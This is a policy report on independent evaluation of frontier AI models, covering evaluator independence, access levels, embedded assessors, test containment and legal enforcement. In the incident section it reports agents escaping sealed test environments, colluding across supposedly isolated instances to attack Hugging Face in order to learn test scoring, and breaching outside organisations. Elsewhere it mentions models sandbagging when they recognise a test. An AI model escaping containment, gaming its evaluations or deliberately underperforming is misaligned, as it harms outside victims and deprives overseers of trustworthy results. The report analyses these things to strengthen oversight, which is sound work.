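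These failures don't show whether a different arrangement would have worked. The best evidence on that comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

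Researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one, plants went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. In the other, of 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Separate teams did back-checks, repeating the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the assigned auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

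Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. Back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Their plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

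This is unusually strong evidence because the two groups differed only by chance at the start. Its main limitation is that the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool or the back-checks.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment is even more useful for AI than it was in Gujarat, because evaluators of the most capable models have only a handful of potential clients. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor that lost one client could find others. The international ethics code for accountants treats it as a threat to independence if one listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. Even an evaluator that earned all its income equally from five developers would exceed that threshold, with 20% coming from each.

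Random assignment is less useful. If only two evaluators are qualified to test for biological risks and one is lenient, the developer still gets the lenient one half the time. The organiser would also have to draw evaluators separately for each type of risk.

Back-checks carry over in part. A chimney has a true emission level that a second team can measure, whereas two honest teams may disagree about a model's ability. But a second team can check whether the first graded its transcripts correctly, and this needn't cost much. Suppose an evaluator graded 50 transcripts and got 10 of them wrong. If a second team picked 5 at random, the chance of finding at least one error would be:

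1 − (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46) ≈ 69%

A second team would have more trouble catching an evaluator that avoided a worrying test altogether. Preregistration would help, although an evaluator could still preregister easy tests.

Many AI evaluators are non-profits whose staff joined because they worry about AI. They are probably less tempted than a commercial pollution auditor to falsify a result for a fee, but they may be more tempted to soften a conclusion to keep access that only the developer can give them.

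### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A harsh report does not cost the evaluator its fee | Somebody has to run the pool, and contributors may leave |
| Assignment by a public body | The developer cannot shop for a lenient evaluator | The body needs expertise and may be slow or political |
| Fixed terms | The developer cannot drop an evaluator after one bad report | A weak evaluator also stays |
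| Several evaluators | One group's omission is easier to notice | More people handle secrets, and experts are scarce |
| Publication rights | Readers can check the evidence | A report could help attackers, and developers may share less |
| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators can report bad news more safely | Motives are hard to prove |

Philanthropy has filled some of the funding gap, but it is unpredictable and too small to support the field, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The article proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first members and providing the first money. This would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer, but developers fund the Forum, and together they could still favour evaluators that none of them found troublesome. People from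 outside the industry should hold most of the votes on the fund's spending, and developers should commit their contributions for several years.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding together. Combining these jobs would save effort, but evaluators would depend on one organisation for both their accreditation and their income.

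Having a public body assign evaluators would do the most to stop developers from choosing friendly ones, but the precedent is discouraging. After the financial crisis, the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning rating agencies to certain new securities. The commission studied the idea but never set up the system. Since the US government currently prefers voluntary arrangements for AI, assignment seems more likely to begin in Europe. As a compromise, the developer could choose one evaluator and a public body could choose a second, so that the developer kept an expert it trusted without controlling every result.

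Fixed-term contracts are cheaper and need no new institution. A contract might run for three years and let the developer end it early only for a listed reason, such as a security breach. The evaluator could then publish a harsh report in the first year without losing the next two years of work. The pressure to please the developer would return as renewal approached, so a single term without renewal would be safer. However, a developer with few qualified evaluators to choose from might soon run out.

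Publication rights should come with a procedure for redactions. The developer could have 30 days to request them on listed grounds, and the report would state the number of redactions and the grounds for each. The evaluator would add a sentence on whether the redactions weakened its conclusions, much as METR did. It could also give the full version to a regulator or to a second evaluator with suitable security, who would confirm publicly whether the evidence supported the findings.

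Protection from retaliation should cover the developer's employees as well as the evaluator. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that fear alone could make interviews less useful. A standard could require developers to tell staff in writing what they may share with evaluators, which would protect honest employees as well as confidential information.

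A standards committee can write several of these remedies as contract requirements: no payment that depends on the result, a minimum term, fixed grounds for redaction, and publication of the main terms. An assessor could check all of them by reading the contract. A committee can't collect money from developers or appoint evaluators, so the two remedies closest to the Gujarat reform would need a government or an agreement among the companies.

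### Whether companies act on the findings

Even an independent evaluation does little good if the developer ignores it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had responded to evaluations. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

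Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific, proportionate response that the company had documented publicly and linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154, or 86%. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

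The 86% could include warnings that companies acted on, because a developer that quietly fixed a flaw without crediting the evaluator would count as having given no response. There can be good reasons to fix a security flaw quietly. The result also depends on the researchers' judgment of which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate. Casper had signed the Forum's letter two months earlier, so he already supported stronger conditions for evaluators.

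The study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether an evaluation changed anything, which is itself a problem. In Gujarat, the auditors' reports went to a regulator that could punish the plant, which is probably part of why more honest readings led to less pollution. Most AI evaluators don't report to anyone with that kind of power. A standard could at least require the developer to answer each significant finding in writing within, say, 60 days, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing. If publishing the answer would help attackers, the developer could send it to the evaluator first and publish it once the flaw was fixed. The evaluator should then have enough access to test whether the fix works.

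## Giving evaluators access and keeping their tests contained

When a model fails at a dangerous task, the evaluator has to work out why. The model may lack the ability, it may have refused, it may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, or a filter may have blocked its answer. An evaluator who can only use the public product often can't tell these cases apart, so she can report only that the model failed under those conditions. More access lets her rule out some of the explanations, but it also gives her more to leak and more ways to cause harm by accident.

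### Three levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates what a developer can give an evaluator into use of the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three access levels, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main security risk |
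|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release, to versions without refusal training and with filters off; the model's written reasoning; basic facts about training | Obvious weaknesses; whether a failure was really a refusal | Hidden abilities and backdoors | Someone misuses the version that doesn't refuse |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; the probability of each token; the filters' responses | Abilities that a little training brings out | Behaviour that shows only in the model's internal workings | Leaked methods for defeating safeguards; clues to the model's design |
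| AL3 (white-box) | Power to inspect and change the model's internal states; full internal test reports; details of the training data | Deliberate underperformance and other hidden behaviour | Unclear, because outside evaluators had not tried it on a closed model by January 2026 | Reconstruction of parts of the model, possibly the weights |

An extra level of access can let an evaluator detect a risk she would probably miss without it. Suppose a model would answer a dangerous question correctly once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator with AL1 access who asks it 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing the correct answer (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). With AL2 access, she can look up the probability the model gives to each token of that answer. If the answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the probability of the whole answer is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001. With very little computing,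 she has found what an attacker would find by asking thousands of times. The method works for short answers with known wording, but not for a hacking task with hundreds of steps.

The EU code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues include that minimum in AL1. Some developers have given much less. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team can run existing benchmarks and try familiar prompts, but it can rarely build a new test or repeat one that went wrong. Better access in other respects doesn't fully make up for the lack of time, since a team gains little from the developer's internal reports if it can't read them. The developer may keep changing the model during a longer evaluation, so a standard could require evaluators to repeat a small part of the work on the released version.

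Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies can clearly provide AL2. Evaluators can work on site or through a controlled interface, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. Evaluators' accounts can expire automatically, and the developer can log what they do. The case for these safeguards comes largely from other industries, and some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow for very large models. But developers have already offered several parts of AL2 separately, including fine-tuning and token probabilities.

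The suggested levels are AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. But someone, usually the developer, has to judge the size of the jump before testing. It would be safer to start every covered model at AL1 and require AL2 if the upper end of any confidence interval comes near a threshold.

### Assurance about the whole company

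Testing a model can't establish whether the developer has switched on its monitors or secured the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a developer's safety and security practices. The levels describe how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusions.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
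- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they take less on trust and assess risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.
- **AAL-3** would have auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

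The top level, AAL-4, is useful mainly because it shows what the lower levels can't rule out. Below AAL-4, a company determined to cheat might show its auditors a different model from the one its staff use, and the auditors might not notice. Several of the 48 authors work for evaluators that would gain business from more auditing, but they don't rank their own current work highly.

Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They suggest occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated checks in between. This would suit a standard well, because an assessor could check whether a report listed its conditions and whether the company was still advertising a finding that had lapsed.

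### What two evaluators could each sign

Suppose a developer asks two evaluators whether a new model can take over a simulated company network. Evaluator A has AL1 access and Evaluator B has AL2 access, both for 20 business days. Each runs the same version of the model ten times with its filters off, and the model fails every time. Evaluator B then fine-tunes the model on 300 solved examples of other attacks, and it succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts.

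Evaluator A could sign this statement:

> The model completed the simulation in 0 of 10 attempts (95% interval: 0 to 28%). We did not train it further. The developer told us its own results do not contradict ours, but we could not check this.

Evaluator B could sign a different one:

> As supplied, the model completed the simulation in 0 of 10 attempts (0 to 28%). After we trained it on 300 examples, it succeeded in 4 of 10 (17 to 69%). The developer described its own tests to us, and none of them involved such training.

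Both statements are true, but they could lead to different decisions. If the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, Evaluator B's second result is the relevant one. If it plans neither, Evaluator A's result is closer to what customers will be able to do, though anyone who stole the weights could do what Evaluator B did. Neither evaluator could sign a statement that the company monitors its own use of the model, because neither examined that.

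Evaluators already publish statements of this kind. METR once received an assurance from OpenAI that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Alongside a note on redactions, every evaluation report should state the evaluator's level of access and any access the evaluator requested but didn't get.

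### What embedded evaluators add

Evaluators embedded in a developer can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff who made them, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in because the problem arose much earlier in development. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, which evaluators cannot learn by prompting the model. Apollo has since become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had something to gain, but the argument is sound. However, evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may come to like them and adopt their assumptions, whatever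 level of access they have.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 18 September Anthropic named its first partner, the consultancy Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' open letter, published the same day, objected to this kind of side business.

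A month later Anthropic came much closer to its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes this as the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without Anthropic's approval, though those in the middle tier see less. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need its permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, is in the lowest tier, although Anthropic said it would consider moving it up. A standard shouldn't count work as an independent evaluation if the developer can block its publication.

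OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out much narrower terms than METR's at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives further details of Apollo's terms.

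| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Code, data and training results relevant to agreed claims; queries to intermediate versions | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
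| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI may withhold material for security, feasibility or intellectual property | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | OpenAI can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

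Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right, at least for this first phase.

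Two of OpenAI's terms deserve a committee's attention. Under the first, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. If Apollo can't find this in the logs and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of reports, but a standard should also require the developer to give a reason for refusing.

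The other is the ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models. Early access to these models is one of the main reasons to embed an evaluator, so the ban removes much of the public benefit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings, which helps, but it is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board. A standard could let the developer keep the details secret but let the evaluator say publicly that an unreleased model has a serious unresolved problem.

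Goodfire's researchers will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, which sounds like AL3, but their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It might still show that outsiders can have white-box access to a closed model without a leak.

### How tests harmed real organisations

The Hugging Face attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

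On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and that code from one model ran on 15 systems. Tom's Guide explains that the models had reached the open internet from environments that were supposed to be sealed.

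In each case the operators relied on isolation that failed. Outside evaluators who build their own test environments could easily make the same mistake, possibly with fewer security staff to notice it. Better access could make the consequences worse, since AL1 already gives evaluators a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

### What a standard should ask of evaluators

AEF-1's main conditions cover what an evaluator receives and discloses, but not how it contains a test. The voluntary practices that US agencies published in October are a better starting point for containment because they cover evaluation as well as training and apply to whoever operates the agents. A standard could turn these practices into firmer requirements.

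Before a test run, someone who didn't build the test environment should try to reach outside systems from within it, and try again after every configuration change. The evaluator should record each attempt for the assessor. Simulated targets should have names and addresses that belong to no real organisation, so that a leak is less likely to become an attack. Strict isolation makes tests less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet, and it may make a model look weaker than it is. The evaluator should therefore supply offline copies of the tools and documents the model needs, and report what was missing.

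**Live monitoring.** OpenAI discovered its own part in the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended. Nobody can read tens of thousands of messages as agents write them, so evaluators need the same tripwires and automatic pauses that developers need in training. Simple events, such as any traffic to an unapproved address, should set them off. A named person with the authority to end the test should be on call throughout, including at weekends, since the July attack began on a Saturday.

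Monitoring is awkward when the developer hosts the test, because anyone who reads the logs also learns the evaluator's private questions. To keep those questions private, the developer could monitor only the network traffic and leave the transcripts to the evaluator.

The evaluator should tell the developer immediately if a model escapes the test environment, and warn any affected organisation within, say, 24 hours, even if nobody yet knows the cause. Its confidentiality agreement must expressly allow these warnings. Otherwise, the evaluator could have to choose between breaking its contract and leaving a victim uninformed. Since some of Anthropic's incidents went undisclosed for months, evaluators should also search their transcripts after each test for breaches that the alarms missed.

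Tom's Guide reports that METR's proposed incident investigations include reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. The same approach would work for an evaluator's own failures, as long as somebody else investigated them.

A standard can't assign liability for damage, but it can require the contract to do so in advance. The fairest default is probably that whoever controls the test environment is liable for containment failures, and the developer is liable for harm that results from facts it withheld about the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing that protect only auditors who follow established best practice and still leave victims a remedy. A containment standard could define that best practice.

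Courts may rule on liability before any standard addresses it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That case is against a developer, but a small non-profit evaluator could not survive a similar one. If a standard requires evaluators to carry insurance, it should let developers buy the cover for them but not cancel it because of an unwelcome finding.

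## How a voluntary standard comes to bind developers

A developer can ignore a published standard until legislators, customers, insurers or judges attach a consequence to ignoring it. Trade law works less directly, by giving governments a reason to choose an international standard over one of their own.

### Reference in law and presumption of conformity

A voluntary standard binds developers most directly when a law names it and requires them to follow it. If the law specifies an edition, legislators know what they are adopting, but the law still requires that edition after the standards committee revises it. If the law specifies no edition, developers must follow each revision, so an unelected committee can change their legal duties.

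The EU usually avoids this choice by using a presumption of conformity, under which meeting the standard counts as meeting the law:

1. The law states the required result in general terms.
2. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard for it.
3. The Commission checks the finished text and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a "harmonised" standard.
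4. Regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. They can still act against the company, but they have to show that it fell short.
5. A company that prefers another method has to prove that the method is good enough.

The standard remains voluntary, but most companies would rather avoid the burden of proof in the fifth step. An ISO standard gains this status only if the European organisations adopt it and the Commission publishes its reference.

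The presumption also protects companies when the standard is poor. If a harmonised standard included a weak test for biological risk, a developer could pass the test and leave the regulator to prove that the model was dangerous. The Commission should therefore begin with the more settled requirements, such as record-keeping and the reporting of results.

### Buyers, insurers and courts

A government can make a standard a condition of its purchases. US agencies generally buy cloud services through FedRAMP, a programme that checks suppliers against a NIST catalogue of security controls. The programme has relied on independent assessors accredited under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. A cloud company may ignore the catalogue, but it then loses a very large customer. Agencies could similarly refuse to buy access to a dual-use model that no qualified evaluator had tested, though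 a developer with enough private customers could forgo those sales.

Private customers already use contracts this way. Many ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's security controls. Desai (2026), whose firm sells this kind of assessment, describes in *Schellman CEO* a new offering that pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These contracts will probably improve reliability more than they reduce dual-use risk, because a bank worries more about an agent leaking the bank's data than about a stranger using the same model to make a pathogen.

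Insurance has a similar limit. An insurer can charge less to a developer that follows a standard, or refuse to cover one that doesn't. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for a pandemic started with a chatbot's help. The losses would also exceed what any policy would cover, so the insurer would cap its payment and have little reason to prevent losses above the cap.

Courts can give a standard force without legislation. A negligence case depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what that care involves, even against a company that never adopted it. However, following common practice isn't a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though few tugs carried them at the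 time.

California legislators considered going further with SB 813, a law on organisations that verify AI safety. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the drafts. An early one gave a developer a defence against injury claims if its model was certified. A later draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This weaker protection gives developers less reason to buy an audit, but it is the right choice while tests are so unreliable, because the earlier drafts would have made it harder for victims to recover damages when an auditor had missed a danger.

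### What trade law adds

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds governments, not developers. Under Article 2.4, a government writing a mandatory technical rule must base it on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim. Under Article 2.5, if the rule pursues a legitimate aim such as safety and follows an international standard, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless someone shows otherwise. Article 5.4 applies a duty similar to Article 2.4's to conformity assessment, so a government setting rules for AI evaluators would have reason to start from ISO/IEC 17025.

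These duties have changed national law before. The EU once reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. An international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for related species if the label distinguished them, for example by country. Peru, which sold a Pacific species, challenged the EU's rule and won in 2002, and the EU changed it.

The agreement doesn't list the organisations whose standards count as international. In 2000 the members agreed on six principles for such standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body applied the openness principle and found that a "dolphin-safe" definition from a regional agreement was not an international standard, because new countries could join that regional agreement only by invitation.

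A standard from SC 42 would meet that test. A text drafted by three American companies, or by the institutes of the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration, probably would not until ISO and IEC had approved it. This is another reason for institutes to take their drafts to SC 42.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade puts less pressure on governments to follow international standards for AI than for goods such as sardines. The agreement covers only goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet is probably a service, for which the WTO's rules on standards are much looser. The agreement also accepts national security as a legitimate aim, so a government could argue that an international test for cyber capability was inappropriate for its needs. A government that loses a dispute can also stall by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members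 to hear appeals since December 2019.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. It doesn't require an outside evaluator.

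No harmonised standard covers these duties yet. Until one does, developers may rely on the code of practice to show compliance. The duty to use qualified external evaluators comes from the code, and the AI Office is still working out how to score those evaluators. A developer that neither signs the code nor follows a harmonised standard must show the Commission in some other way that it complies. This became Meta's position when it declined to sign in 2025.

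The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have an extra year. The Commission can demand documents, have its own experts evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### California

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, makes a company's safety promises legally binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain how they incorporate national and international standards. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty for violations, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). If a developer writes that it will use only evaluators accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the voluntary standard becomes enforceable against that developer. This also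 gives developers a reason to promise very little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on evaluators. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant:

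- can assess the risks of a model and choose suitable metrics and methods
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- manages conflicts of interest, which allows payment by the developer at market rates but not payment that depends on the result
- is free of operational or management dependence on the developer

The agency must also consider existing national and international standards, so an ISO standard for evaluators could come into use in California without a new law, though developers do not have to hire a verifier. The agency can suspend a verifier for a conflict of interest, a misleading application, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. SB 813 set a January 2028 deadline for the criteria, but Newsom brought it forward to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

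The second law, AB 1405, deals with auditors more broadly. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without joining a state register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the conditions. An auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, keep its evidence for ten years, and report any material gaps in its access. It may not audit controls it helped design. An audit team must collectively have the necessary skills. Its members may not discuss employment with the company during the audit, and none may audit work for which they were materially responsible at the company in the previous 12 months.

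The job rule would have applied to the METR team member who was talking to Anthropic during the November assessment if that assessment had been a covered audit, but it probably wasn't. The law covers only audits of internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a laboratory that tests whether a model can help with a pathogen might never have to register. An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule. Another weakness is that licensed accountants satisfy the independence and competence rules by following their own profession's standards, which require competence but were written with financial accounts in mind.

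On 18 November Newsom released the recommendations of a four-person expert group. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The group also asked the state to consider assigning evaluators to developers, the reform closest to the Gujarat experiment. The recommendations have no force until legislators pass them.

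The federal government may try to stop California first. In December 2025 President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could replace some of the state rules. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July and would set duties that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, large developers would publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check each year whether they followed it, but only very large ones would have to retain a verifier licensed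 by the Commerce Department.

The verifier would have a harder job than the auditor. An auditor can find that a company fully followed its framework even if the framework is inadequate. The verifier would judge whether following the framework as written would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company uses the model internally.

According to Fathom (2026), which has promoted this model for years, the bill lets competing verifiers choose their testing methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work. Competition should encourage better methods, but developers can also choose the most lenient licensed verifier. Amuse on X worries instead that too few organisations will qualify for new developers to get an appointment. To address this, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the market every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer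 considers third-party audits insufficient and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

The bill would also override frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might reach a floor vote in December.

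### The White House accord and the Paris call

Under the accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them, and have a committee of independent directors receive the reports. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the one-page text creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. The text also does not name the auditors or set technical standards for what they should test.

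The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports from a White House statement:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
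| 31 January 2027 | Aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

The deadline for hiring auditors is oddly a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will check. A company could choose the auditor first and then write standards that suit it. An international standard would be useful, since six companies with six sets of internal standards will produce reports that nobody can compare. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories' agreement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

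The Paris call of 9 November has signatories from more countries. The governments of France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit reports ten company signatories, while Libnanews (2026) reports seven. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, and the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and results that aren't sensitive would go into a public directory. The directory could become the most useful part because outsiders could see which evaluators appear repeatedly and what they found.

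Google, Meta and the governments of the US and China had not signed. Libnanews notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

### If a developer hired an unqualified evaluator

Suppose a developer hires a consultancy that has never tested an AI model and that helped design the controls it is reviewing. The consultancy writes a favourable report, and the developer releases the model.

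| Text | Status in December 2026 | Consequence for the evaluator | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Doesn't count as a qualified external evaluator | A signatory breaks the code and loses its easiest way to show compliance; a fine is possible if it also breached the Act |
| California's SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; register due by January 2029 | Could lose its registration and face referral to the attorney general | None under the two laws on evaluators; an SB 53 penalty if it broke its own framework |
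| California expert group | Recommendations only | No licence, or a revoked one | Would probably still owe the state a proper test |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No licence, or a revoked one | A very large developer would not have met its duty |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None | None |
| Paris call | Voluntary | None | None |

Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts, so nobody could say with authority that the consultancy was unqualified. The developer might still face legal trouble if it exaggerated the review in public, since American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims.

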